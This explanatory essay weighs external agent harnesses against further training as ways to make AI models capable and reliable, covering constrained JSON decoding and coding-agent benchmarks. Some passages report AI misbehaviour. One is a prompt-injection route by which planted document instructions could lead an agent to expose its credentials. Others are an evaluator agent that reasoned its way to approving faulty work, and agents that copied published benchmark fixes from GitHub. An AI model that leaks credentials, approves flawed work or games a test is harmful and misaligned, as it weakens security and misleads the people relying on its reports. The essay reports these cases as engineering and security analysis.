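# External Harnesses or Further Training: Two Ways to Make an AI Model Capable and Reliable

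## What training and harnesses each change, and the two arguments

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Training sets these weights, and they stay fixed while people use the model. Most people use the network through ordinary software that companies build around it. This software gathers the relevant files, sends the network a prompt, and carries out some of the actions its output requests while blocking others. Engineers call it a harness or a scaffold. Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (May 2026) uses "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the loop that runs the model, but notes that the makers of coding products use "harness" for everything that isn't the model. In that broad sense the two words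 mean the same thing, and the network inside is the core model.

An AI system can be improved by training the model further, which changes its weights, or by rewriting the harness, which does not. Either can raise capability (whether the system can do a task at all) or reliability (how consistently it does the task over repeated and varied attempts). Researchers and engineers disagree about which deserves the effort. Some expect better-trained models to make today's harnesses obsolete. Others argue that training never eliminates every error, so software outside the model will always have to check and limit what it does.

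### One request, with and without a harness

Suppose a programmer types "fix this bug" to a core model alone. A small program splits the words into tokens (short pieces of text, each with a number), and the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one and appends it, and the process repeats until the output is complete. The model has received three words and no code, so the best it can produce is a question or a guess at what bugs usually look like. It can't open a file or run a test, and it keeps nothing from one call to the next.

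*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. Codex puts the programmer's request, such as "fix this bug", at the end of a longer prompt. The rest of the prompt contains general instructions, definitions of the tools the model may request (a shell for running commands, a planning tool, web search), a description of what the shell may access, and the working folder. The model then outputs either a final message or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this command and report the output". If it is a tool call, Codex runs the command, appends the result to the prompt and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model outputs a final message for the user.

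ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* gives a plausible sequence for fixing a bug in a login module. Codex reads several files, runs the tests to see which fail, edits the code, and runs the tests again. It then fixes a fault flagged by a linter, a program that scans code for style and structural errors, and runs the tests once more.

In each pass, the core model processes text with the same weights, and only the input changes. By the fifth call, the prompt contains the actual code and error message, so a model that could only guess at first can now write the repair. The prompt also keeps growing, and every model has a context window, the maximum length of text it can process. When the conversation passes a threshold, Codex replaces the history with a shorter substitute. The model loses any information the substitute leaves out, which can affect whether it fixes the bug.

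### How further training changes the weights

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) needs example inputs, each paired with an output worth copying. For the bug, that means the bug report and the code on one side and the full transcript of a good repair on the other, written by a person or by a stronger model. The training program feeds in the input and looks up the probability that the model gives to each token of the example output. From these it computes a loss:

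L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here θ stands for the weights, x for the input and yₜ for the t-th token of the example. The loss is low when the model gives the example a high probability. The training program uses calculus to find which way to move each weight to lower the loss, moves the weights a small step that way, and repeats this over the whole collection. The model learns to reproduce what the examples show, but it gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes unless the examples happen to contain some.

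Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no worked answers. It needs tasks, an environment in which to attempt them, and a score, the reward. The reward can come from a test that passes or fails, or from a second model that has learned human preferences; it can arrive once at the end or at every step. The model makes several complete attempts at a task, each of which is a rollout, and the training program makes the better-scored ones more likely. In one widely used method, group relative policy optimisation, the program compares each rollout's reward rᵢ with the average of its group:

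Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄

The original version also divides by the spread of the rewards. When Aᵢ is positive, the program adjusts the weights to make that rollout's tokens more probable, and when Aᵢ is negative, it makes them less probable. If the model tries to fix the bug eight times and two attempts pass the tests, the average reward is 0.25, so Aᵢ is +0.75 for each success and −0.25 for each failure.

If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every Aᵢ is zero and the weights don't change. With a pass-or-fail reward, this method therefore can't teach a task that the model never solves. The signal for removing a fault also gets weaker as the fault gets rarer. If a model fails once in a thousand attempts, fewer than one in a hundred groups of eight will include a failure. Developers can search for inputs that still cause failures, but they can only train on the ones they find.

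RL for agents also takes place inside a harness. To train Deep Research, its agent for long web searches, OpenAI had to create browsing tasks, build tools for the model to use during training, and provide a browser and a place to run code, according to Inference by Sequoia's *How OpenAI Built its Groundbreaking Deep Research Product ft. Isa Fulford*. Developers who choose training therefore usually still need a harness, and they must choose which decisions to train into the model and which to leave to the surrounding software.

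### Four jobs of a harness

A harness is software that supplies a model with information and tools, adds computation by calling the model repeatedly, checks outputs, and enforces limits. Training is a much better substitute for some of these jobs than for others, so it doesn't make sense to be for or against harnesses as a whole.

Training can put general knowledge into a model's weights, but not the current state of a company's code. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that built a product entirely with Codex. The team found that the agent couldn't use anything outside its context, including design decisions that engineers had settled in chat threads. They first tried one giant instruction file, but it crowded out the task and went out of date, so they replaced it with a file of about a hundred lines that works as a table of contents. Training does compete with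 harnesses in choosing what to look up next, which older harnesses scripted but a model can learn to do.

A harness can add computation by calling the model repeatedly. It can prompt the model for a plan, then a draft, then a critique of the draft, or collect several attempts and keep the best. Training is the strongest alternative to a harness here, because reasoning models, which developers train with RL to write out a long chain of thought before answering, do much of that planning and self-correction in a single call.

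Checks are harder to place, because they come in two kinds. *Harness engineering for coding agent users (2026)*, an article on the software writer Martin Fowler's website, separates computational checks (tests, type checkers, linters), which are fast and give the same answer every time, from inferential ones, in which a model reviews the work. Either kind is called a verifier. Better training makes the first draft right more often, so a verifier has fewer errors to find. It can also make the model run the tests without prompting. But a test result is evidence from outside the model, and the model can't produce it by being more confident. The article also concedes that neither kind of check reliably catches a misdiagnosed problem or a misunderstood instruction, and that no check can establish correctness if nobody specified what correct would be.

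Enforcement is a limit applied by software outside the model, and it holds whatever the model outputs as long as that software works. In Codex, the same limit appears twice. The prompt describes the sandbox, the closed-off area in which shell commands run. That description is information, which the model may or may not follow. The sandbox itself is enforcement, because a forbidden command fails even if the model produces it. Bolin points out that Codex sandboxes only its own shell tool. Tools that a user connects from elsewhere need their own limits. Training can make the model attempt a forbidden action less often, but it does not make the action fail when the model attempts it.

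A single component can do two of these jobs. For example, a test suite is a check when its results go back to the model, and enforcement when it blocks faulty code from entering the product.

### The case for training

The historical argument is older than language-model agents. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) describes a pattern that recurred over seventy years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into a program, which improves and then levels off, and a more general method using far more computation overtakes it. In chess, massive search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. The same happened in Go about twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical models beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and deep learning later relied even less on human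 knowledge and more on computation.

Sutton's explanation is that researchers plan as if the computation available to them were fixed, in which case human knowledge is one of the few ways to do better. But computation keeps getting cheaper, on a timescale only slightly longer than a research project. Knowledge built in by hand then becomes a burden because it complicates the program in ways that make it harder to scale. He grants that building in knowledge and scaling computation needn't conflict in principle, but they compete for researchers' time.

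The lesson counts against hand-written procedures in harnesses. A flowchart that makes the model plan first, then search, then summarise is the kind of human knowledge that Sutton expects to lose to methods that scale with computation. The lesson counts much less against harnesses in general, because Sutton names two such methods, learning and search, and a harness that runs a model a thousand times and keeps the attempts that pass a test is doing search. People who quote the essay against all scaffolding tend to leave out search.

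Noam Brown, who worked on OpenAI's first reasoning models, made this claim about language models in a 2025 Latent Space interview, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*. He called harnesses a crutch and said that "the ideal harness is no harness". As evidence, he described the elaborate systems that engineers built before reasoning models, which called GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without trained reasoning, many times to get something like reasoning out of it. Reasoning models did better when simply asked the question, and the old scaffolding often made them worse. Brown expects the scaffolds now built on reasoning models to become unnecessary too, along with routers, which decide which of several models should handle a request. He said a scaffold is worth having if it helps a product now, but advised against spending six months building something that may last six months.

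Brown's "no harness" position still allows a chess-playing model to use a tool that checks whether a move is legal. He objects to letting the model make an illegal move, be told so and take it back, because a robot that has broken something can't undo the damage. He also thinks that fine-tuning data keeps its value, since a company can use the same tasks and scores to train the next model. A hand-built workflow can't be reused in this way. This difference is real, and it is probably the most useful part of his argument for someone deciding where to put money.

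Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, takes a similar view of his own product. On the Latent Space podcast episode *Claude Code*, he called it "the thinnest possible wrapper over the model" and said that all the secret sauce is in the model. *Is Harness Engineering real?* (2026), Latent Space's survey of the dispute, repeats the quotation and adds that his team was rewriting the wrapper from scratch every three or four weeks. This counts slightly against his view, since even a thin wrapper needed constant work. Still, Cherny said that the rewrites made it simpler, as Brown would expect.

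In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*, Josh Tobin and Isa Fulford, who led the Deep Research project, explain why training should outperform hand-built harnesses. Tobin recalls building agents at a startup as a graph of operations, where a person fixed the overall order of steps and a model chose among options at some points. This approach produced a prototype quickly but failed in real use, because nobody could foresee every situation the agent would face and the models were making decisions they hadn't been trained to make. End-to-end RL removes both problems because the score applies to the finished piece of research, so the model can learn any sequence of steps that leads there. Fulford adds that no script could match the way the trained model changes its search strategy after reading something unexpected. She would still use a fixed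 graph for a specific, predictable workflow.

Tobin is one of the clearest advocates of training, but he thinks the harness, not the model, should enforce hard rules. If the model must not touch a certain database, he says, it is better to write that rule in ordinary code.

### The case for harnesses

A 2024 essay on the Berkeley AI Research blog by the computer scientist Matei Zaharia and others gave this side its best-known term, "compound AI systems". Databricks, the data company Zaharia co-founded, draws on the essay to define such a system as one that tackles a task by combining several interacting components, such as models, document search and tools. The essay argued that the best results increasingly came from these systems rather than from single models. Jared Quincy Davis, one of its co-authors, went further in TWIML AI's *Infrastructure Scaling and Compound AI Systems with Jared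 Quincy Davis* (2025), arguing that a well-designed combination can be faster, more accurate and cheaper than one model at the same time. *Agent Harness Engineering*, an essay on the engineer Addy Osmani's website, makes the boldest version of the claim, that a decent model in a great harness beats a great model in a bad one. It relies on the writer's own experience, which is hard to weigh. Measurements of the same model in different harnesses have given conflicting results.

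In March 2026 an engineer at Anthropic described building whole applications with a harness of three agents. A planner turned a one-sentence request into a full specification, a generator wrote the code in stages, and an evaluator clicked through the running program and sent back a list of faults. The evaluator was separate because models tend to praise their own work, and the engineer found it far easier to make a separate judge sceptical than to make the generator self-critical. At first, the evaluator found real faults but then reasoned its way to approving the work anyway, and the engineer changed its prompt over several rounds to fix this.

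The engineer gave the same request, a program for making retro video games, to the model Claude Opus 4.5 alone and to the full harness. The model alone produced something that looked right, but the characters in the game didn't respond to the keys. The harness produced a playable game, but it cost more than twenty times as much. The model alone wasn't given the same budget to retry or keep working, so the comparison doesn't show whether it could have produced a playable game without the harness. The result also comes from one request and one person's judgement.

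The engineer's later changes to the harness are better evidence about the dispute. When Claude Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer began removing parts, on the principle that every component of a harness "encodes an assumption about what the model can't do on its own". The division into stages was unnecessary, since the new model built for over two hours without it. The engineer kept the planner, because without it the generator attempted too little, and moved the evaluator to the end of the run. The evaluator was unnecessary for tasks that the model already handled, but it still caught missing features on harder ones. In a browser-based music studio, it found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button recorded nothing.

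An earlier component was useful for even less time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as its context window filled, so Anthropic's engineers added resets that cleared the window and passed notes to a fresh agent. Opus 4.5 no longer did this, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that the resets "had become dead weight". Brown could cite all of this. The engineer who did the work concluded instead that the range of useful harnesses shifts rather than shrinks as models improve, because a stronger model makes harder tasks worth attempting. Both views fit the facts so far. They will conflict only if the harder tasks also stop needing anything beyond the bare loop.

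Lopopolo describes a larger project, in which a team that began with three engineers produced about a million lines of code through Codex over five months, none of them typed by hand. Written guidance alone didn't keep so much code coherent, so when a written rule wasn't enough, the team turned it into a linter or structural test. For example, code in one layer of the program may depend only on certain other layers, and a check fails automatically if it breaks this rule. Lopopolo concludes that the discipline in software work now lies more in the scaffolding than in the code itself. There was no comparison team, the estimate that the work took a tenth of the usual time is the team's own, and he says he doesn't know how the arrangement will change as models get better.

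One argument for this practice doesn't depend on how good current models are. A language model's last computation, the softmax, turns raw scores into probabilities that are all greater than zero, so training can reduce the probability of an unwanted output from one in a hundred to one in a million, but not to zero. Developers can make the model give the same result for the same input by always choosing the most probable token, but they still can't test every input it will receive. At one failure in a million, a service that carries out ten million actions a day would average ten failures a day. Small error rates also add up over the steps of a long task.

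Advocates of training can fairly reply that harness software has faults of its own, and that it adds little once the model fails less often than the program guarding it. A harness can also enforce only rules that a program can apply, such as "never write to this database", which excludes rules like "don't misunderstand the customer". This reply is stronger for accidents than for attacks, because an attacker searches for the one input in a million that causes a failure instead of sampling inputs at random.

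Anthropic describes an earlier version of its hosted agent service in which the code Claude wrote ran in the same container as the access credentials. To get the credentials, an attacker who planted instructions in a document only had to make Claude read its own environment. The engineers could have limited what the credentials allowed, but they noted that this would assume Claude couldn't do certain things with a narrow credential, and that this assumption gets weaker as the model gets stronger. They instead moved the credentials to where the code couldn't reach them. A better model was a reason to add enforcement in this case, even though it had been a reason to reduce scaffolding in the case of context resets.

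Nearly everyone quoted so far has something to sell. Latent Space describes the dispute as "Big Model" against "Big Harness", with each side marketing its own product. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to models, and OpenAI was also offering reinforcement fine-tuning as a service when Brown recommended it. Databricks sells a platform on which customers assemble compound systems, and Davis runs a computing company, Foundry. But OpenAI and Anthropic also have an interest in harnesses, since Anthropic now sells a hosted one and OpenAI develops Codex, whose code it gives away. Tobin's exception for hard rules and Anthropic's admission that parts of its harness had become useless deserve the most weight, because each goes against the speaker's interest or argument.

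### What each side should expect to see

If Brown is right, an engineer should be able to remove a component from a harness after a model generation or two without making results worse. The advantage of an elaborate harness over a generic one (a minimal loop that evaluators use unchanged for every model) should shrink with each generation. Where a harness still helps, it should be possible to train the model on what the harness produces until it does as well without it, a process known as internalisation. Given the same tasks and budget, changing the weights should improve results more than rewriting the prompts. If elaborate harnesses kept their full advantage over several generations, on tasks of the same difficulty, that would be strong evidence against his view.

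Supporters of harnesses should expect the same weights to give clearly different results in different harnesses, for the newest models as well as older ones. They should also expect trained models to still make too many errors for long tasks, and outside checks to remove most of those errors. Their case would be weaker if the benefit came only from the extra computation that harnesses use, because a reasoning model can do that computation without a harness.

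The two sides disagree least about enforcement, which also has the clearest tests. A trained limit should fail at some rate, and more often when someone searches for failures. An enforced limit should hold whatever the model outputs, and fail only where the software has a fault or nobody has extended the limit to the tool in question. A trained limit that withstood determined attack as well as an enforced one would remove the strongest reason for keeping the harness. If enforced limits kept failing because of faults and gaps in the software, their guarantee would be much weaker in practice than it is by definition.

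## Valid JSON: training a format or enforcing it

Whether a model can fill in a form correctly is a small question, but developers have tried both approaches on it and measured the results. Programs exchange much of their data as JSON, a text format in which braces enclose named fields, each with a value. A schema describes which fields a record must have and what type of value goes in each. A schema for invoices might require three fields: `customer`, which is text; `total`, which is a number; and `paid`, which is either true or false. This record satisfies it:

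`{"customer": "Ada Brown", "total": 120.5, "paid": false}`

If the model writes `"paid": "not yet"`, or puts a sentence before the opening brace, the program that receives the record may reject it or crash. Training can teach the model the format, or software can stop it from writing anything else. These two methods are unusually easy to compare because a short program can determine exactly whether a record is valid.

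OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reports a score for each approach on the company's own benchmark. OpenAI trained a new version of GPT-4o to understand complicated schemas, and its output matched the schema 93% of the time. An older model, GPT-4-0613, scored below 40%, though the two models differ in much more than this training. OpenAI considered 93% too unreliable for developers, so it added enforcement, and the score rose to 100%. At 93%, a company that processes ten thousand invoices a day would get about 700 records that didn't match the schema.

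### How constrained decoding works

The enforcement that OpenAI added is called constrained decoding. It changes only how the program picks each token from the model's probabilities. Software first translates the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that generates the valid records and no others. After each token, a parser compares the text so far with the grammar and works out which tokens could still lead to a valid record. The software sets the probability of all other tokens to zero, which engineers call masking, and rescales the rest so that they add up to one:

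q(t) = p(t) / Z if the grammar allows token t, and q(t) = 0 otherwise

Here p(t) is the model's own probability for the token, and Z is the total probability of the tokens the grammar allows. Suppose that after `"paid":` the model gives 60% to `"no"`, 30% to `false` and 10% to `true`. The grammar allows only `false` and `true`, so Z is 0.4, and the program picks `false` with probability 75% and `true` with probability 25%. The weights haven't changed, but the probability of `"no"` is now exactly zero, which training can't achieve.

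The mask is applied after the model computes the token probabilities and before a token is chosen, so whoever builds it needs access to those probabilities. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) notes that OpenAI's service didn't reveal them, so outside developers couldn't use the method with its models. They had to check the finished text and ask the model again if the format was wrong.

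OpenAI's guarantee has exceptions. The model can still refuse an unsafe request, the output can reach its length limit before the closing brace, and the service accepts only part of the schema language. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) measured such gaps by testing six enforcement systems on about 10,000 real schemas. The best system supported twice as many schemas as the worst. OpenAI's and Google's systems generally accepted the fewest, but their output complied very reliably with those they accepted. Outlines, an open-source system, often timed out because it took between 40 seconds and ten minutes to process some common schema features. A small Llama model without enforcement had the lowest compliance and did especially badly on hard schemas. Guidance did best overall, but the Guidance project also hosts the benchmark, so its lead needs independent confirmation.

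### Valid records with false values

A grammar can require `total` to be a number, but it can't ensure that the number matches the invoice. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models a source text, a question and a schema, then compared each value in the output with a reference answer that people had reviewed. Enforcement was off in the main test. On ordinary text, GPT-5.4 produced a valid record 99.97% of the time, but only 48.6% of its records were correct in every field. The highest share of individual values that any model got right was 83.0% on text and 23.7% on meeting transcripts. In one error that no schema check would catch, a model wrote "25 to 35" for a target market that the speakers had described as 15 to 35 years.

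The scoring was strict enough to count "United States" as an error where the reference had "American", and to mark a correct list wrong if its order differed. The researchers also turned reasoning off wherever the provider allowed it. The models' rate of harmful errors is therefore probably lower than these figures suggest, but the gap between valid and correct output is too large for scoring alone to explain.

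Developers can narrow the gap by adding constraints to the schema, such as requiring an answer to be a whole number between 0 and 999, but only if they know those constraints in advance. A proof checker can verify every step of a formal proof, but a program can't determine an invoice's correct contents without reading it.

### How masking can distort a choice

Masking can also change which valid record the model produces. Suppose a model starts its output with A 90% of the time and with B 10% of the time. Only 10% of its continuations after A are valid, while all of its continuations after B are. One way to get valid output is to let the model write freely, discard every invalid attempt and try again. Valid outputs starting with A make up 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of all attempts, and those starting with B make up 0.1 × 1 = 10%. Among the valid outputs, the share starting with A is therefore

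0.09 / (0.09 + 0.10) ≈ 47%

A mask that works token by token gives a different result. At the first step, both A and B can still lead to valid output, so the mask removes neither, and the program picks A 90% of the time. After A, the mask forces the output into one of the few valid continuations, even though the model assigned them low probability. Discarding and retrying would instead reject most outputs that start with A, because most of them are invalid.

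If the correct outputs are the ones that start with B, the model is right 10% of the time with the mask and about 53% of the time with retries. The mask also makes errors harder to detect. Without it, a program could reject the 81 of every 100 attempts that are visibly broken, but the mask turns them into well-formed wrong answers. Retrying would take this model more than five attempts on average for each valid output, and with a strict grammar and a long record it might never produce one.

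Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, demonstrated the effect with Mixtral-8x7B. When they asked the model for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, it complied about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar that accepts only 00000 and any five-digit string starting with 1. With the mask on, 30% of the outputs ended in 1. About half the outputs began with 0, and from there the mask allowed only more zeros.

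The exact remedy is to multiply the probability of each next token by the chance that an unconstrained continuation from there would be valid, which is 0.1 after A and 1 after B. Park and colleagues call this chance "expected future grammaticality". Nobody can compute it exactly for a large model, so their algorithm, ASAp, estimates it from earlier samples and corrects the probabilities as it goes. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) reports that ASAp can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge, which makes it impractical for a service that has to answer once and quickly.

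Training is a more practical way to reduce the distortion. If nearly all of the model's own continuations are valid, whichever token it starts with, the mask removes almost nothing, and masking and retrying give nearly the same results. This is a reason beyond the last seven points to combine training with masking, as OpenAI does.

### Whether formats harm reasoning

In *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), Zhi Rui Tam and colleagues reported a broader problem. Strict formats tended to lower accuracy on reasoning tasks, though they could raise it on classification, where the model only has to choose a label. Field order also mattered, because a model that must answer first can't base its answer on reasoning it writes afterwards. When the model answered freely and a second step converted the answer to the required format, accuracy hardly changed. The company dottxt replied the same year, in *Say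 What You Mean*, that the comparisons between constrained and unconstrained output were unfair.

A format can interfere in two ways. The prompt asks for JSON, which may change how the model reasons, and the mask then removes tokens. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated the two effects by running the same prompts with and without the mask, on problems in mathematics, science and logic. Six open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) averaged 61.5% accuracy when they answered freely, 57.3% when asked for a format, and 55.7% when the mask was added. Most of the loss therefore came from the request. The mask also raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%. Lee and colleagues also found that the formatted answers were usually shorter than the free ones, and that correct answers most often turned into wrong ones where the length changed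 most.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, went further and argued that with the same prompt and output format, the mask doesn't hurt at all. They have a short proof. Take a correct answer y that satisfies the grammar, and hold the model's reasoning before it fixed. At each step, masking divides the probability of the next correct token by Z, which is never greater than one. Over the whole answer,

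P_masked(y) = P(y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T) ≥ P(y)

so the correct answer can only become more likely. The proof is sound, but it compares masking with a single free attempt, in which every invalid output counts as a failure. In the example with A and B, it guarantees only that an answer starting with B keeps its 10%. It doesn't rule out that retrying would do much better. It also doesn't apply when the mask covers the reasoning itself, where Nguyen and colleagues agree that the effect can go either way.

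In their experiments, on models with up to 32 billion weights, masked output matched or beat unmasked output under the same prompt, which agrees with the proof. The result differs from that of Lee and colleagues at least partly because of scoring. Nguyen and colleagues count a correct answer in a broken format as wrong, while Lee and colleagues recover the answer from the broken text and give credit for it. Strict scoring is appropriate when a program has to read the record, but lenient scoring is better for testing whether the model reasons worse. The largest gains in the newer experiments, up to 17.4%, came from adding information about the answer to the grammar, such as that it must consist of exactly four letters.

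Both groups found that it usually helps to reason first and format afterwards. A harness can arrange this with two calls, one for a free answer and one to convert it. A model with trained reasoning can do it in a single call by thinking in ordinary text before it writes the record. Lee and colleagues tested both approaches on the open-weight models. Two calls significantly improved results in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened them in 2, while trained reasoning improved them in 43 and worsened them in 11. Training can therefore already replace most of what the second call does, but with a higher risk of making results worse.

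Three newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano, lost little or no accuracy when the prompt asked for a format, even with reasoning turned off. Their developers haven't published enough to show whether they trained the models specifically for this. Still, better models seem able to overcome the loss that Tam and colleagues reported, as advocates of training would predict.

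### Current models with and without the mask

How much the mask adds now depends heavily on the model. *Lot Machine* (2026), a study of extracting data from auction catalogues, found that the mask helped most models slightly. Large models did reasonably well with instructions alone, but small compressed models on local computers produced no valid JSON without the mask. For code, *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) reports that a well-matched constraint helped a model with 2 billion weights more than one with 32 billion.

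Good models still fail on large schemas. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) asked models from the GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude 4.5 families to fill in a 369-field schema from company financial reports. With the schema supplied and the providers' default settings, none produced a valid record. The number of fields and the length of the output each caused much more trouble than deep nesting.

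Enforcement doesn't always improve even validity. Singh and colleagues tried the providers' own enforcement on 115 meeting transcripts. The share of valid records rose from 86.0% to 95.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash but fell from 86.9% to 80.8% for GPT-5.4. They don't explain the fall, but one possible cause is that some outputs hit the length limit. The accuracy of the values changed by at most about three points. In *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), a much larger model, Hermes-4-405B, dropped from 92.5% accuracy on its first attempt with plain JSON to 35.0% under enforcement.

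GPT-5.4-nano's results suggest how such a collapse can happen. The model did well with enforced JSON, but when Lee and colleagues enforced XML, another format with named fields, its accuracy in mathematics fell from 88.9% to 29.5%. It filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of calculating. Its predecessor, GPT-5-nano, scored 86.7% with the same prompt and grammar. According to Lee and colleagues, the likely explanation is that OpenAI trained the newer model for JSON and that the skill didn't carry over to other grammars.

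*GrammarRL* (2026) describes training a model by reinforcement learning with the mask on, so the reward depends on the complete masked output. A model that keeps starting with A and producing a poor but valid record can then learn to start with B, which it would never learn to do from the mask alone.

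## Coding agents: the same model in different harnesses

A coding agent takes dozens of steps to fix a bug in a large program, so its harness can affect the result at many points. Researchers can keep the model's weights fixed, change the harness and count how many bugs the agent fixes, which is an unusually direct way to measure what a harness adds.

Many of these experiments use SWE-bench, a collection of 2,294 problem reports from twelve Python projects on GitHub. The agent receives a report and the project's code from before the fix, then edits the code. A program runs the project's tests, and the repair counts only if they all pass.

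### Custom tools for GPT-4 Turbo

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) argued that language models, like human programmers, need purpose-built tools for writing code. To change four lines in the middle of a file from a plain Linux shell, a model must either rewrite the whole file or compose a fiddly search-and-replace command. The shell then doesn't show whether the edit went in the right place.

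SWE-agent, the harness they built, added three tools. A viewer shows a hundred numbered lines of a file at a time. A search tool lists up to fifty matches, and if there are more, it returns a request for a narrower query. An editor replaces a range of lines and displays the result. If a linter finds that the edit would break the program's syntax, the editor discards it and shows the model the error. SWE-agent also kept the prompt short by cutting all but the last five tool outputs to one line each.

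With these tools, GPT-4 Turbo solved 12.47% of the full benchmark. The best earlier system, which looked up relevant files and asked a model for the repair in one call, had solved 3.8%. To measure how much the tools contributed, Yang and colleagues also tested GPT-4 Turbo with a plain shell on SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 tasks. When both prompts included a worked example, the model solved 11.0% of the tasks with the shell and 18.0% with SWE-agent. Without the example, it solved 7.3% and 16.3%. The tools therefore added between seven and nine points. The paper also gives a larger gain of 10.7 points, but that figure compares SWE-agent with the example to the shell without it.

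Yang and colleagues then removed or changed one part at a time. Without the editor, the score fell to 10.3%, about the level of the plain shell. With the editor but no linter, it was 15.0%. In just over half of the runs on the full benchmark, at least one edit failed because of a syntax error. The model eventually got an edit right 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time if its first try failed.

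Adding a tool can make an agent perform worse. When the harness showed search matches one at a time, as many text editors do, the model stepped through all of them until it ran out of money or context. It solved 12.0% of the tasks this way, compared with 15.7% with no search tool. One percentage point on this subset is only three repairs, so some of the smaller differences could be chance, but the editor accounted for 23 of the 54 repairs.

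### A loop of about a hundred lines

Members of the same team later wrote mini-SWE-agent, which has none of these tools. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) describes it as a deliberately minimal harness of about 100 lines. It runs the same basic loop as Codex, but its only tool is a shell. It never shortens the conversation, so a run ends early if the text outgrows the context window. The SWE-bench team keeps a leaderboard on which every model runs in mini-SWE-agent, so that the scores reflect the models and not the software around them.

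Current models do very well in this harness. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a hand-checked selection of 500 tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 37 of the 45 hardest tasks and 93.1% of 391 easier ones. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model they ran on their own machines, solved about 71% of the easier tasks. GPT-4 Turbo's 12.47% came from the full benchmark, which is less carefully selected, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Still, the difference in tasks probably explains only part of such a large rise.

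Liu and Han also repeated the most important of the 2024 tests on a newer model. They removed the file-editing tools from Claude Code and ran Claude Opus 5 on the 45 hardest tasks. The result was within one task of the unmodified runs. In the 2024 test, GPT-4 Turbo made over 40% fewer repairs without the editor. With only 45 tasks, Liu and Han could have missed a small loss, but not one that large. This is good evidence for Noam Brown's prediction that better models make scaffolding unnecessary, at least for tools that compensate for a specific weakness.

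SWE-bench has serious faults. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that its tests are often too weak to catch patches that don't fix the problem. In 2026 OpenAI concluded that SWE-bench Verified was no longer useful for measuring coding ability, and the research institute Epoch AI rated it flawed. In 71% of Liu and Han's early runs with DeepSeek and Qwen models, the agent downloaded the published fix from GitHub, so they had to cut off network access.

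These faults matter less when comparing harnesses than when comparing models, because the same model runs on the same faulty tests in each harness. But if a model learned some of the fixes during training, it can reproduce them in any harness, and the harnesses will look more alike than they are.

### Swapping harnesses in 2026

In February 2026 METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, tested whether Claude Code and Codex beat its own general-purpose harnesses, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Triframe makes several extra model calls before each action. One call produces strategic advice, others propose actions, and others rate the proposals. The harness then carries out the highest-rated action.

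METR measures an agent's time horizon, the length of task it completes 50% of the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled human. To estimate the uncertainty, METR recalculated the horizons on many resamples of its results. Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer horizon in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples. GPT-5 had a longer horizon in Codex than in Triframe in only 14.5%, which favors Triframe, but the difference isn't statistically significant.

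The conditions somewhat favoured METR's own harnesses. People mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, whereas METR's tasks run unattended, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help when no user was present. METR also tested GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, which may work much better in Codex. Preliminary measurements suggest that METR had paired each model with whichever of METR's two harnesses suited that model better. Token limits probably weren't a factor, since quadrupling the budget barely changed Claude Code's result.

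Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026), compared three open-source harnesses (Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK) with two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5. They drew 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a benchmark of command-line work that ranges from fixing bugs to training small models. For the same model, pass rates in any two harnesses differed by 0 to 8 percentage points, and only the largest gap had a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero. Tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

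Each harness also had its own typical way of failing, which was the same for both models. For example, runs in OpenCode tended to idle until time ran out, while those in OpenHands-SDK tended to fail at verification or reach the limit on turns. So the harness influenced the agent's behaviour, though it had little effect on how many tasks the agent solved.

A difference of 8 points on 50 tasks is four tasks. Vats and Golev ran each combination of model and harness once, and an agent's scores on two attempts at the same 50 tasks can differ by that much. Liu and Han therefore tested seven models in three harnesses (Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent) and compared each harness swap with a rerun of the same model on the same tasks in the same harness. On the 45 hardest tasks, the median share of tasks whose outcome changed was 13% for a rerun, 13% for a harness swap and 26% for a model swap.

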